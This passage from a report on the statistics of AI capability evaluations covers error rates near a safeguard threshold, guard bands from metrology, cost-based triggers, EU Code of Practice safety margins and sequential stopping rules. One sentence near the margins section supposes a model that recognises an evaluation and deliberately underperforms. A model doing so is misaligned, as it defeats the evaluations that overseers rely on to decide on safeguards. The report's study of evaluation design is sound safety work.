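The developer would need about 2,000 tasks to meet the 3.4-point specification with those 100 human-checked answers, but only about 370 with 400 human-checked answers in the same proportions. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of loss. With 100 human-labelled and 10,000 AI-labelled answers, every practical method they tried performed worse than an ideal test that knew the grader's error rates exactly.

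### Where the tested models lie

The specification limits errors at two true scores. Medical studies often report a single misclassification rate for a whole population instead, but for AI that rate could mislead because it depends on which models are tested. The evaluation with 203 independent tasks and a trigger at 59.5% misclassifies about 3.5% of models if their true scores are spread evenly from 20% to 100%. If the true scores are spread evenly from 55% to 65%, the same evaluation misclassifies about 25% of models (10% misses and 15% false alarms). A developer could make the overall rate look excellent by including many old, weak models that no one would expect to reach the threshold.

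Cases near a threshold can be common. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) studies manufacturing, where "capability" means how consistently a process keeps parts within their permitted dimensions. It found that true values close to the approval threshold were common in a dataset with 880 dimensions. AI developers may face the same problem if their models improve in small steps, because several successive models may then have true scores close to the threshold.

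The population also affects what a single result means. Suppose a model passes 118 of 200 tasks, or 59%. If all true scores were equally likely beforehand, the probability that its true score is above 60% is about 38%. If earlier results and training data led the developer to expect about 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the probability is about 63%. If the developer expected 50%, with the same standard deviation, it is about 8%. A developer with an incentive to avoid safeguards could choose a prior that lowers this probability, so basing the specification on fixed true scores seems safer than basing it on an assumed population.

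Even a Bayesian probability may leave out some of the uncertainty that matters to the developer. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, calculate the probability that a model's success rate on a given prompt exceeds a chosen value. Their method saves many runs by repeating the most informative prompts. But it treats the set of prompts as fixed and measures only the variation between repeated answers, so it would leave out error from the choice of tasks.

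### Can the gap between models stand in for biological variation?

Model 2 limits a laboratory test's imprecision to half the variation within a person. The nearest equivalent for AI might be the gap between successive models, since an evaluation that cannot distinguish one model from the next is little use for tracking progress. On the harder version of the virology test, o3 scored 9 points higher than o1. Reducing the standard error to half that gap, 4.5 points, requires about 119 independent tasks when the true score is near 60%.

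With 119 tasks and a trigger at 59.5%, the hypothetical developer would miss a model with a true score of 65% about 10% of the time and raise a false alarm for a model with a true score of 55% about 16% of the time. Both rates exceed the chosen limits, because the gap between two models is unrelated to the consequences of crossing the threshold.

The analogy also fails for a more basic reason. A patient's level fluctuates around a set point, whereas successive models usually improve, so the gap between them is mostly a trend. Treating that trend as scatter would produce perverse limits. If progress sped up and the gap doubled, the rule would allow twice the standard error, even though a single release could then jump well past the threshold. On the single-answer version of the virology test, the gap was zero, so the rule would require a standard error of zero.

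Variation between repeated runs of one model is closer to biological variation, because the results fluctuate around a fixed average. But evaluators cannot use it to determine how small the total error must be for a decision about safeguards.

### What published evaluations achieve

Under Model 3, the limit would come from the best precision that evaluators currently achieve, which can be roughly estimated from the sizes of published tests. Reed and colleagues describe a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, and Bowyer and colleagues give the sizes of several well-known benchmarks. The table shows how each test would perform with the hypothetical developer's threshold of 60% and trigger of 59.5%, assuming its tasks were independent. These tests have other purposes, and many of their tasks are related, so most of the figures are probably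 too favourable.

| Test | Tasks | Standard error at 60% (points) | Misses at 65% | False alarms at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 15 | 12.6 | 25% | 45% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | 33 | 8.5 | 24% | 32% |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning competitions | 75 | 5.7 | 15% | 23% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | about 300 | 2.8 | 2% | 6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, program repair | 500 | 2.2 | 0.5% | 2% |

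By this measure, the larger benchmarks are more precise than the hypothetical decision requires, and the smaller ones fall well short. But the largest tests are often the least specific to a danger. Bowyer and colleagues note that researchers studying advanced or specialised abilities increasingly use small sets of expensive, high-quality tasks. Meeting a limit based on the best general benchmarks might therefore be too expensive for a biological-weapons test, but a limit based on typical tests of that kind might be too loose for the decision.

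Developers' reports do not always show how precise their evaluations were. Reed and colleagues examined three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three gave results for versions of the same virology test, but only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals. None stated concrete conditions under which its conclusions about a model's capabilities would be wrong. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, and practice may have improved since.

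Guidance from 2026 is stricter. The network's document recommends reporting standard errors or intervals with every result and running each item several times. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments in January on a draft guide that, according to ExecutiveGov, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating scores as absolute. These recommendations would help outsiders judge whether an evaluation was precise enough, but they do not set a maximum error.

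An interval can also be misleadingly narrow because it describes the wrong quantity. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, applied several methods to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that intervals were narrower for accuracy on the fixed questions than for accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and that some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. Their statistical model narrowed the intervals for the wider population by estimating how difficult each question was, but it required more assumptions about the data. A developer could use it to get more precision from the same tasks, but would first have to check that those assumptions hold for the evaluation that triggers its safeguards.

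## Can a safety margin make up for an imprecise score?

A developer who cannot run a more precise evaluation can start safeguards at a measured score below the threshold. The distance between that trigger and the threshold is a safety margin. The margin makes misses rarer and false alarms more common, but it does not make the score more precise.

### Guard bands

Manufacturers and testing laboratories face the same choice when they check a product against a limit, and they call the margin a guard band. The main international guide is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML). OIML shares the text with seven other bodies, including the international federation of clinical chemists and ILAC, which represents laboratory accreditors.

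The guide distinguishes a tolerance limit, which applies to the true value, from an acceptance limit, which applies to the measured value. In an AI evaluation, the tolerance limit is the threshold, the acceptance limit is the trigger, and the guard band is the interval between them. A decision rule specifies in advance which verdict follows from a measured value. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation service, describes the rule as an agreed process.

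The simplest rule sets both limits at the same value. Metrologists call this simple acceptance. They also call it shared risk, because the buyer and the seller share the consequences of wrong decisions.

Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting an item that fails the specification, and producer's risk is the chance of rejecting one that meets it. Each is named after the party that the mistake usually harms. For an AI model, acceptance means release without the stronger safeguards, so consumer's risk is the chance of a miss and producer's risk is the chance of a false alarm.

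A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors follow a bell curve, an item measured exactly at the acceptance limit then has a 2.3% chance of being outside the specification.

OIML gives the example of a factory whose resistors must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500 ohms. The measurement has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 ohms, and the factory accepts only resistors that measure within 0.18 ohms of the target. Of 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification. The factory accepts 83 of these and one of the 10 faulty ones, which cuts the share of faulty resistors from 10% of those made to about 1% of those sold. But 7 of the 16 resistors it rejects meet the specification.

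A guard band can also reduce the risk of wrongly finding that a limit has been exceeded. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide for analytical chemists, describes guard bands that make either acceptance or rejection more reliable.

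If developers gave AI models the same benefit of the doubt as speeding drivers, they would add safeguards only with clear evidence that a model was over the threshold. With 200 tasks, a threshold of 60% and 95% confidence, the trigger would be 65.7%, and a model with a true score of 65% would go without safeguards more than half the time. The direction of the margin therefore determines whether safeguards require evidence that a model is over the threshold, or going without them requires evidence that it is under. That choice can't be made on statistical grounds alone, and OIML treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision.

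### The price in false alarms

In the running example, the developer has 200 independent tasks and an unbiased score. Suppose it now wants at most a 5% chance of missing a model whose true score is exactly 60%. This is stricter than the earlier requirement, which limited misses only for models at 65%. The standard error at 60% is 3.46 points, and the multiplier for a 5% miss rate is again 1.645, so

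margin = 1.645 × 3.46 = 5.7 points

and the trigger is 54.3%. In whole tasks, the developer adds safeguards from 109 passes upwards. Four times as many tasks would halve the margin, which would put the trigger at about 57.2%.

The table compares the false alarms under each plan. Its last column is based on 100 hypothetical models that don't need the safeguards, with true scores spread evenly from 40% to 60%.

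| Plan | Trigger | Misses at 60% | False alarms at 57% | False alarms at 55% | False alarms at 50% | False alarms among 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, no margin | 60% | 50% | 20% | 8% | 0.2% | 7 |
| 200 tasks, with margin | 54.3% | 5% | 78% | 58% | 11% | 29 |
| 800 tasks, no margin | 60% | 50% | 4% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 3 or 4 |
| 800 tasks, with margin | 57.2% | 5% | 47% | 11% | almost 0% | 14 |

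With 200 tasks, the margin cuts misses at the threshold from 50% to 5% but quadruples the false alarms. Only more precision can narrow the range of true scores in which the result is largely luck. The margin leaves that range as wide as before but shifts it so that nearly all of it lies below the threshold, where a wrong result is a false alarm. If the developer also wanted to limit false alarms to 10% for a model with a true score of 55%, the sample-size formula would require about 830 tasks.

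A safety margin works as intended only if the standard error used to calculate it is right. If the 200 tasks come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the standard error is 5.1 points and the margin should be about 8.5. A developer who overlooked the grouping and used 5.7 would miss a model at the threshold about 13% of the time instead of 5%. The margin also depends on the assumed shape of the errors. In a Eurachem example that LabRulez reproduces, a sample measured at 3.3 nanograms per gram passes because the acceptance limit is 3.6. If the chemists had assumed a bell curve, the limit would have been 3.2 and the same sample would have failed.

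### A trigger based on the costs of the two mistakes

The 5% in this calculation is itself a choice, and decision theory can derive it from how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, given its score. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, after subtracting what the safeguards would have cost. Without safeguards the expected loss is p × M, and with them it is (1 − p) × F. Safeguards are the better choice when

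p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the model is more likely than not to be over the threshold. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the developer should act once that probability reaches 1/20, or 5%.

To turn this probability into a score, the developer also has to say how likely each true score was before the test. If all were equally likely, the cost ratio leads directly to a trigger for the 200-task evaluation:

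| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60.0% |
| 4 | 20% | 57.1% |
| 9 | 10% | 55.6% |
| 19 | 5% | 54.3% |
| 99 | 1% | 51.9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 49.3% |

A developer who picks a 5% limit on misses at the threshold implicitly treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody can estimate that ratio well for a biological weapon, but the trigger is not very sensitive to it. Raising the ratio from 99 to 999 lowers the trigger by less than 3 points. At ratios this high, though, the trigger depends on the far tail of the bell curve, where small departures from the assumed shape matter most.

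The trigger can be more sensitive to what the developer believed beforehand. Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, but earlier results led the developer to expect a score of about 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The trigger rises from 55.6% to about 59.4%, which removes most of the margin. An outside reviewer should therefore ask what the developer expected beforehand, as well as how it weighed misses against false alarms.

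The rule also treats all misses as equally bad, though a model with a true score of 75% is presumably more dangerous than one at 61%. A fuller calculation would count a miss as worse when the true score is higher, but the developer would then need to estimate how dangerous a model is at each score.

### How much testing is worth paying for?

The same costs can determine how precise the evaluation should be. Thompson and Fearn (1996), in *What exactly is fitness for purpose in analytical measurement?*, proposed that a measurement is fit for its purpose when it minimizes the expected loss, including both the cost of measuring and the losses from error.

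*Analytical and sampling strategy, fitness for purpose, and computer games* (2005), a briefing from the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee, sets out the reasoning. A supplier tests batches of copper for arsenic, which must not exceed 1 part per million. If a batch contains 0.8, a test with an uncertainty of 0.2 will wrongly reject it about 16% of the time. Halving the uncertainty cuts this to under 3% but, as a rule of thumb, quadruples the cost of testing. As uncertainty falls, the cost of testing rises more and more steeply, while the cost of wrong decisions shrinks. The total cost is lowest where a little more testing costs as much as the loss it avoids.

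Food scientists have found such minimums in practice. *Optimised uncertainty at minimum overall cost to achieve fitness-for-purpose in food analysis* reports one for testing pistachios for aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. More precise tests cost more to run, but less precise ones raised the expected losses from rejected batches, lawsuits and damage to reputation. *The context of sampling uncertainty* describes a study of lettuce in which researchers came close to the best level of uncertainty by sampling 40 heads instead of 10.

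For the running example, assume that each task costs $4,000, which is roughly what each document cost in the contract test that Bowyer and colleagues mention. Assume also that a false alarm costs $10 million, that a miss costs $190 million, and that the true score is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 80%. All these figures are hypothetical. If the developer resets the trigger for each size of evaluation, the expected costs per model are:

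| Tasks | Trigger | Cost of tasks | Expected loss from wrong decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.9% | $0.4 million | $2.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 200 | 54.3% | $0.8 million | $1.8 million | $2.6 million |
| 400 | 56.0% | $1.6 million | $1.3 million | $2.9 million |
| 800 | 57.2% | $3.2 million | $0.9 million | $4.1 million |

The total is lowest at about 215 tasks, where one more task costs $4,000 and avoids an expected loss of $4,000. Halving or doubling the number of tasks adds only about $0.3 million to the total, so the exact number is not critical. If the developer could reuse the tasks for ten models, each task would cost a tenth as much per model, and the best number of tasks would rise to about 1,000.

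About four fifths of the expected loss from wrong decisions comes from false alarms, because the margin has already made misses rare. So if a miss cost ten times as much, or $1.9 billion, the best number of tasks would rise only from about 215 to about 270, while the trigger score would drop by about 2 points. The cheaper response to a greater danger is mostly to widen the margin rather than add tasks. Once a developer uses a suitable margin, extra precision mainly reduces the number of models that get unnecessary safeguards.

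This conclusion holds only for random error. *A decision theory approach to fitness for purpose in analytical measurement* (Fearn, Fisher and colleagues, 2002) develops the theory for decisions to accept or reject a batch and explicitly excludes systematic errors. OIML assumes that laboratories have already corrected every significant systematic error they know of. AI developers often cannot meet that condition, especially when they are unsure whether their elicitation has shown what the model can do.

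### The EU Code of Practice

European guidance on AI already calls for safety margins, including for this kind of error. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission confirms in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the chapter on safety and security, which applies only to the most advanced models.

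Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based mainly on what a model can do. They must then include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk and take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

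- the sources of risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because of incomplete elicitation, and signatories should consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- the safeguards may fail, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off.

This margin is broader than a guard band. When a model scores below a tier, the margin works much like a lower trigger. When a model has reached the tier and has safeguards, the margin must also cover the chance that the safeguards fail. Some developers set early-warning levels that serve a similar purpose to the lower trigger.

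#### Comparing a model with a safer one

Appendix 2.2 also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin", this time explicitly to allow for measurement errors and missing information. It applies when a company wants to reduce some of its duties, such as bringing in external evaluators, because a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.

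A margin is necessary because a more capable model can, by chance, score no higher than the reference model. Suppose the reference model has a true score of 60% and the new one 65%, and the developer tests each on its own set of 200 tasks. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 4.8 points, so the new model would score no higher than the reference about 15% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the developer would have to require a score about 3 points below the reference. A new model exactly as capable as the reference would then qualify only about 27% of the time. Testing both models on the same tasks would usually make the comparison more precise, so the margin could be smaller.

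#### Standards for full and lighter tests

Samwald and colleagues also set standards for the evaluations in a full risk assessment, which a company must carry out at least before it puts a model on the market. The evaluations must be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. A company can show this through, among other things, large enough samples, measures of statistical power and repeated runs under different conditions. Evaluators must elicit at least as much capability from the model as the relevant misusers could.

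Between full assessments, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, which need not meet these standards. They may run them when a model reaches a given stage of development or amount of training computation, for example. A lighter test needs a wider margin to catch the same models. With 50 tasks, the 5% limit on misses at the threshold would require a trigger score of 48.6%. This wider margin may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a fuller assessment rather than directly to safeguards.

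#### A margin without a number

The Code doesn't specify how wide either margin should be or what rate of misses is tolerable. Two companies with the same score on the same test could therefore reach different decisions and both argue that their margins were appropriate. But they must detail the margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

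The AI Office could ask every company for the tolerable miss rate, the standard error and the allowance for each systematic error, which together determine the margin. Requiring the same margin in points from everyone would make little sense, because a point means different things on different tests. The breakdown would be useful because a narrow margin is less burdensome for the developer, but the public bears much of the risk.

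Others have raised similar concerns about companies' discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, notes that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections, but that companies still partly define what counts as safe. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind companies' safety claims, which would make those choices visible without dictating them.

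The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), interprets a different part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and the Office could use these reviews to say more about margins.

### Margins for errors nobody has measured

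A developer can calculate a margin for random error but has to judge how much to allow for an unknown bias. Suppose the developer in the running example fears that incomplete elicitation lowers scores by up to 4 points. In the worst case, a model with a true score of 60% would average 56%, and the developer would have to lower the trigger to about 50.2% to keep misses at 5%.

How many false alarms this extra margin adds depends on whether elicitation was incomplete. If incomplete elicitation lowers every score by 4 points, false alarms are about as common as they were with the trigger at 54.3% and no bias, because the lower trigger only cancels the shortfall. If elicitation was complete, a model with a true score of 50% would set off a false alarm about 48% of the time instead of 11%. More tasks would help only a little, because even with unlimited tasks, the trigger could not rise above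 56% unless the developer had better evidence about elicitation.

Allowances for several such errors add up quickly. If the developer also expects that new tools could raise the model's score by 3 points before the next assessment, the trigger drops to about 47.2%. If neither concern proves justified, about 64 of the 100 hypothetical models between 40% and 60% would get safeguards they did not need, compared with 29 if the margin covered only random error.

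Simply adding the allowances is safer because the errors they cover will not tend to cancel. Incomplete elicitation only makes a model look weaker, and new tools seldom make it less capable. Metrologists normally combine independent uncertainties by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total, but that method suits errors that are as likely to raise a result as to lower it.

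A developer can base the judgement on the past accuracy of similar assessments, which the Code mentions. It can retest its earlier models with newer prompts and tools and record how far their scores rise. If the scores of five earlier models rose by between 1 and 6 points, an allowance of 6 points would have covered every shortfall found so far. The next model's shortfall could still be larger, particularly if the model can recognise an evaluation and deliberately underperform.

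## Should precision tighten as a score approaches the threshold?

Precision should tighten as a score approaches the threshold, but only up to a point. As a model's true score gets closer to the threshold, the number of tasks needed to tell which side it is on grows without limit, and the mistakes that are hardest to prevent may do little harm. How much to tighten depends on what happens when a model just past the threshold gets no safeguards.

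### How fast the requirement grows

Suppose again that the threshold and the trigger are both 60%, and that the score is unbiased and the tasks are independent. To keep misses at 5%, the true score must be at least 1.645 standard errors above the trigger. If p is the true score and d its distance from the trigger, both written as fractions, the number of tasks is

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / d²

The last column uses the hypothetical price of $4,000 per task.

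| True score | Distance (points) | Largest standard error (points) | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 6.1 | 57 | $0.2 million |
| 65% | 5 | 3.0 | 246 | $1 million |
| 62% | 2 | 1.2 | about 1,600 | $6 million |
| 61% | 1 | 0.6 | about 6,400 | $26 million |
| 60.5% | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 26,000 | $100 million |

Halving the distance between the score and the threshold quadruples the number of tasks required, so the developer had to set a smallest difference that matters. With that difference set at 5 points, the requirement stops growing at 246 tasks, or at 203 with the slightly lower trigger of 59.5%.

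The table starts from the true score, which the developer doesn't know. The developer can either make the test precise at the threshold from the start, or begin with a rough test and add tasks if the result is close to the threshold.

### Precision at the decision value

Laboratories that measure troponin, the protein that injured heart muscle releases, take the first approach. A common cut-off for diagnosing a heart attack is the 99th percentile, the level that only 1% of healthy people exceed. *Cardiac Troponin Assays* (Apple, Sandoval and colleagues, 2017) gives limits for imprecision at exactly that level. A CV of up to 10% meets the guidelines, 10% to 20% is still clinically usable, and above 20% is unacceptable.

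Emergency departments also use much lower cut-offs to decide who can safely go home after a single blood test. Aakre, Apple and colleagues, in *Lower Limits for Reporting High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Assays*, calculated how precise the test must be at each of them. Laboratories report troponin in whole nanograms per litre (ng/L). If the cut-off is 5, a patient whose true level is 5 gets a result below it only when the instrument measures 4.4 or less, an error of at least 0.6. To keep such errors to 5% of these patients, the CV can be at most

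0.6 / (1.64 × 5) = 7.3%

If 20% of them may get the wrong result, a CV of 14.3% is enough. If only 5% may, the CV can be at most 12.2% at a cut-off of 3 ng/L and 4.1% at 9 ng/L, because the same 0.6 ng/L is a smaller share of a higher cut-off.

Aakre and colleagues also want laboratories to check their instruments every day with one sample slightly above the low cut-off and another at the 99th percentile. Bias matters a great deal near a cut-off. Without bias, a patient exactly at the cut-off is equally likely to get a result above or below it, but if a new batch of reagent shifts the instrument by one standard deviation, 84% of these patients get a result on the same side. Many emergency patients have levels close to the low cut-offs, and in one study the share with a result in the low-risk range varied from 15% to 30% depending on the batch.

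AI developers could borrow this check by keeping an older model whose true score is near 60% and retesting it whenever the tasks, tools or graders change. A shift in its score would reveal a bias near the threshold, where bias affects decisions.

Examiners can also make a test more precise at the pass mark by choosing suitable questions. Measurement Research Associates' *Targeting Multiple Choice Examinations for Accurate Outcomes* (2008) recommends this for professional certification, because questions whose difficulty is close to the pass mark give the most information about borderline candidates. In the Rasch model, a common statistical model of examinations, the chance p of a right answer depends on the candidate's ability minus the question's difficulty. The information from one question is p(1 − p), which is greatest when the candidate has a 50% chance. Results vary most at 50%, but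 the chance of a right answer also changes fastest with ability there, which outweighs the extra variation. About 2.4 questions that borderline candidates have a 12% chance of answering correctly give as much information about them as one question at 50%.

This method is harder to apply to a capability evaluation. Dropping the easiest and hardest tasks changes what a score of 60% means, so the developer would have to estimate each task's difficulty and score the model on a scale of ability instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) points out that such methods typically need a bank of questions of known difficulty, which may not exist for new or safety-critical tasks. A single scale of ability may also describe AI models poorly, since a model can excel at one task and fail another that looks similar.

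### Retesting in the grey zone

The second approach reserves extra effort for borderline results. These fall in a grey zone, the range around a threshold where one measurement isn't enough to classify a model. The zone's width depends on the error rates the developer will tolerate. Suppose the developer wants at most a 5% chance of clearing a model that is exactly at 60%, and at most a 10% chance of imposing safeguards on one just below it. With 200 tasks, the grey zone runs from 54.3% to 64.4%. The developer can clear models that score below that range and add safeguards to those that score above it. With 800 tasks, the zone shrinks to between 57.2% and 62.2%.

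Programmes against parasitic worms face the same calculation when deciding whether an area needs treatment. *Assessment of the required performance* calculated the width of the grey zone for 1,168 theoretical diagnostic tests and six treatment thresholds. It allowed a 5% chance of treating too little and a 10% chance of treating too much, the same rates as the hypothetical developer's.

A grey zone can reduce the number of tests that need repeating. Staff at a Turkish hospital had repeated 754 urine drug tests on the same samples without a fixed rule, and only about 25 results had crossed the cut-off. In *Reducing the need for repeating urine drug testing with the gray zone*, Huysal, Üstündağ and colleagues (2023) then used each test's measurement uncertainty to draw a zone around its cut-off. For amphetamine, with a cut-off of 500 nanograms per millilitre, the zone ran from 345 to 655. Only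 211 of the 754 tests fell inside their zones and needed repeating. Huysal and colleagues report that every result that crossed the cut-off was inside its zone, although the range they give for cannabinoids starts slightly below the zone.

Retesting the same urine sample checks only the instrument, and rerunning the same AI tasks would be similarly limited. A developer whose model scores in the grey zone therefore needs new tasks.

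Even a second measurement may not show which side of the threshold a borderline score belongs on. In *A detailed analysis of borderline results in the QuantiFERON-TB Gold-Plus assay*, Shin, Ha and colleagues (2025) studied a blood test for tuberculosis infection at a Korean hospital, where 8% of 9,645 results were borderline. Of 43 untreated people with a borderline result and at least two later tests, 13 changed category. Some of their immune responses may really have changed, since the first follow-up typically came about a year later.

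Some laboratories retest only on one side of the cut-off. *Delineating a Retesting Zone Using Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* proposes retesting US healthcare workers whose tuberculosis result is positive but close to the cut-off, because 75% of such results later turned negative. This spares people needless X-rays and drugs. Retesting on only one side would be risky for safeguards. Suppose a developer accepts every score under 60%, but retests any model that scores 60% or more on 200 fresh tasks and clears it if the second score is under 60%. A model with a true score of 65% then has two chances to be wrongly cleared, and the probability of that error rises from 7% to 13%. It is safer to retest borderline results on both sides of the threshold and calculate one score from all the tasks.

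### A short screen, then a longer test

With a screen, the developer runs few tasks unless the first result is unclear. The lighter-touch tests in the EU Code of Practice can play this role. In the running example, the developer could proceed as follows:

1. Run 50 tasks.
2. If the score is under 48.6%, stop without safeguards. If it is over 71.4%, stop and add them.
3. Otherwise run 203 fresh tasks and add safeguards if the score on those reaches 59.5%.

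The limits in the second step are 1.645 standard errors either side of the threshold. A model with a true score of 65% has a 0.8% chance of being wrongly cleared by the screen and an 82% chance of going on to the longer test, which misses it 5% of the time. Its total chance of a miss is 0.8% + 82% × 5%, or about 4.9%. For a model at 55%, the same calculation gives a 9.1% chance of a false alarm, so the procedure meets the developer's original limits of 5% for misses and 10% for false alarms.

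During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that takes the idea further and checks the result after every item. To use it here, the developer names the two true scores that the test must tell apart, 55% and 65%, and keeps a running ratio that starts at 1. The ratio shows how many times more probable the results so far would be for a model at 65% than for one at 55%. Each pass multiplies it by 0.65/0.55, or 1.18, and each failure by 0.35/0.45, or 0.78. The tolerable errors determine when to stop:

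- add safeguards when the ratio reaches (1 − 0.05)/0.10, or 9.5;
- stop without safeguards when it falls to 0.05/(1 − 0.10), or 1/18;
- run another task if it is in between.

Results that end the test at the upper limit are at least 9.5 times as likely for a model at 65% as for one at 55%. If the test ends there 95% of the time for the stronger model, it can end there at most 10% of the time for the weaker one (95%/9.5). By the same reasoning, the lower limit keeps misses to 5%.

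The developer adds safeguards when the model has about 5.4 more passes than a 60% pass rate would give, and clears it when it has about 6.9 fewer. After 50 tasks, that means adding safeguards at 36 or more passes and clearing the model at 23 or fewer. After 200 tasks, the limits are 126 and 113. The gap between the limits stays the same in passes but shrinks as a share of the tasks.

The table compares the average number of tasks. Wald's figures are slightly too low because his approximation treats the ratio as ending exactly at a limit, when it usually ends a little past it.

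| True score | Single test | Screen, then longer test | Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 203 | 72 | 34 |
| 50% | 203 | 167 | 67 |
| 55% | 203 | 214 | 112 |
| 60% | 203 | 233 | 155 |
| 65% | 203 | 217 | 97 |
| 70% | 203 | 169 | 54 |
| 80% | 203 | 63 | 27 |

Both procedures run the most tasks on models near the threshold, and nobody has to know in advance which models those are. Neither is designed to classify a model whose true score is exactly 60%. For such models, Wald's test stops after about 155 tasks on average and triggers safeguards roughly 56% of the time, which is acceptable because the developer decided to tolerate either result for true scores between 55% and 65%.

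Some tests run much longer than the average. For a model at 60%, roughly a quarter of Wald's tests would run past 203 tasks and about 6% past 400, so a developer needs to set a maximum length. The US nursing licence examination has one. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the computer chooses each question to suit the candidate's estimated ability and stops once it is 95% certain that the candidate is clearly above or below the passing standard. Candidates very close to the standard get questions until they reach the maximum. NCSBN's *Maximum-Length Exam Rule* (2013) explains that the computer then drops the 95% rule and passes anyone whose final estimate is above the standard. This always produces a decision, but for a candidate right at the standard, that decision is little better than chance. A developer could instead add safeguards whenever the evaluation reaches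 its maximum without a clear result, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

Staged tests reduce the cost of running and grading tasks, but not of writing them, because the full set must be ready in case a model is borderline. The saving is therefore largest when a developer reuses tasks for many models or when each attempt is expensive. Pilditch notes that a single task in some evaluations of AI agents uses hundreds of dollars of computing. The tasks must also come in random order, and related tasks should go in as whole groups, because Wald's calculation assumes independence.

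### Adding tasks until the score looks right

Adding tasks after a close result makes mistakes more common unless the developer plans in advance when to stop. Suppose a developer that would rather avoid safeguards checks the score after 50, 100, 150 and 200 tasks, and stops the first time it is under the 60% threshold. A model with a true score of 65% would score under 60% on a single 200-task test about 7% of the time. With four chances to stop, the developer will wrongly conclude that the model is under the threshold about 30% of the time, mostly because the score after 50 tasks is so uncertain. No score is falsified, and the final report might look like an ordinary 50-task evaluation.

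Even a developer acting in good faith can be misled by checking results repeatedly. An ordinary 95% confidence interval excludes the true score 5% of the time. If a developer checks such an interval at five equally spaced points and stops whenever it excludes the threshold, the chance of being misled at least once is about 14%, and with ten checks it is about 19%. Wang and colleagues warn that if evaluators keep repeating ordinary evaluations, the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches certainty.

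Planning the checks in advance makes it possible to correct for repeated checking. For five equally spaced checks, a standard correction extends every interval 2.41 standard errors on each side of the score instead of 1.96, which brings the overall error rate back to 5%. The final interval then needs about 50% more tasks to be as narrow as an uncorrected one.

If the developer wants to check the score after every task, it can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain how to build one from a betting game. For each possible true score, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that this score is wrong. To bet against 60%, for example, the gambler could multiply the money by 1.2 after each pass and by 0.7 after each failure.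 If the true score is 60%, the game is fair, because 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The sequence excludes a score once the gambler betting against it reaches $20, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true one. If the true score is 80%, the gambler betting against 60% will typically reach $20 after about 40 tasks.

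The developer can stop as soon as the sequence excludes every score on one side of the threshold. For a model right at the threshold, that may never happen. Otherwise, being able to check the results at any time requires only a little more testing, which accounts for the small logarithmic term in Wang and colleagues' result.

### Stopping rules for language models

Several recent methods save a large share of the work in evaluating language models, though they don't all concentrate it near a threshold.

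| Method | What it decides | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
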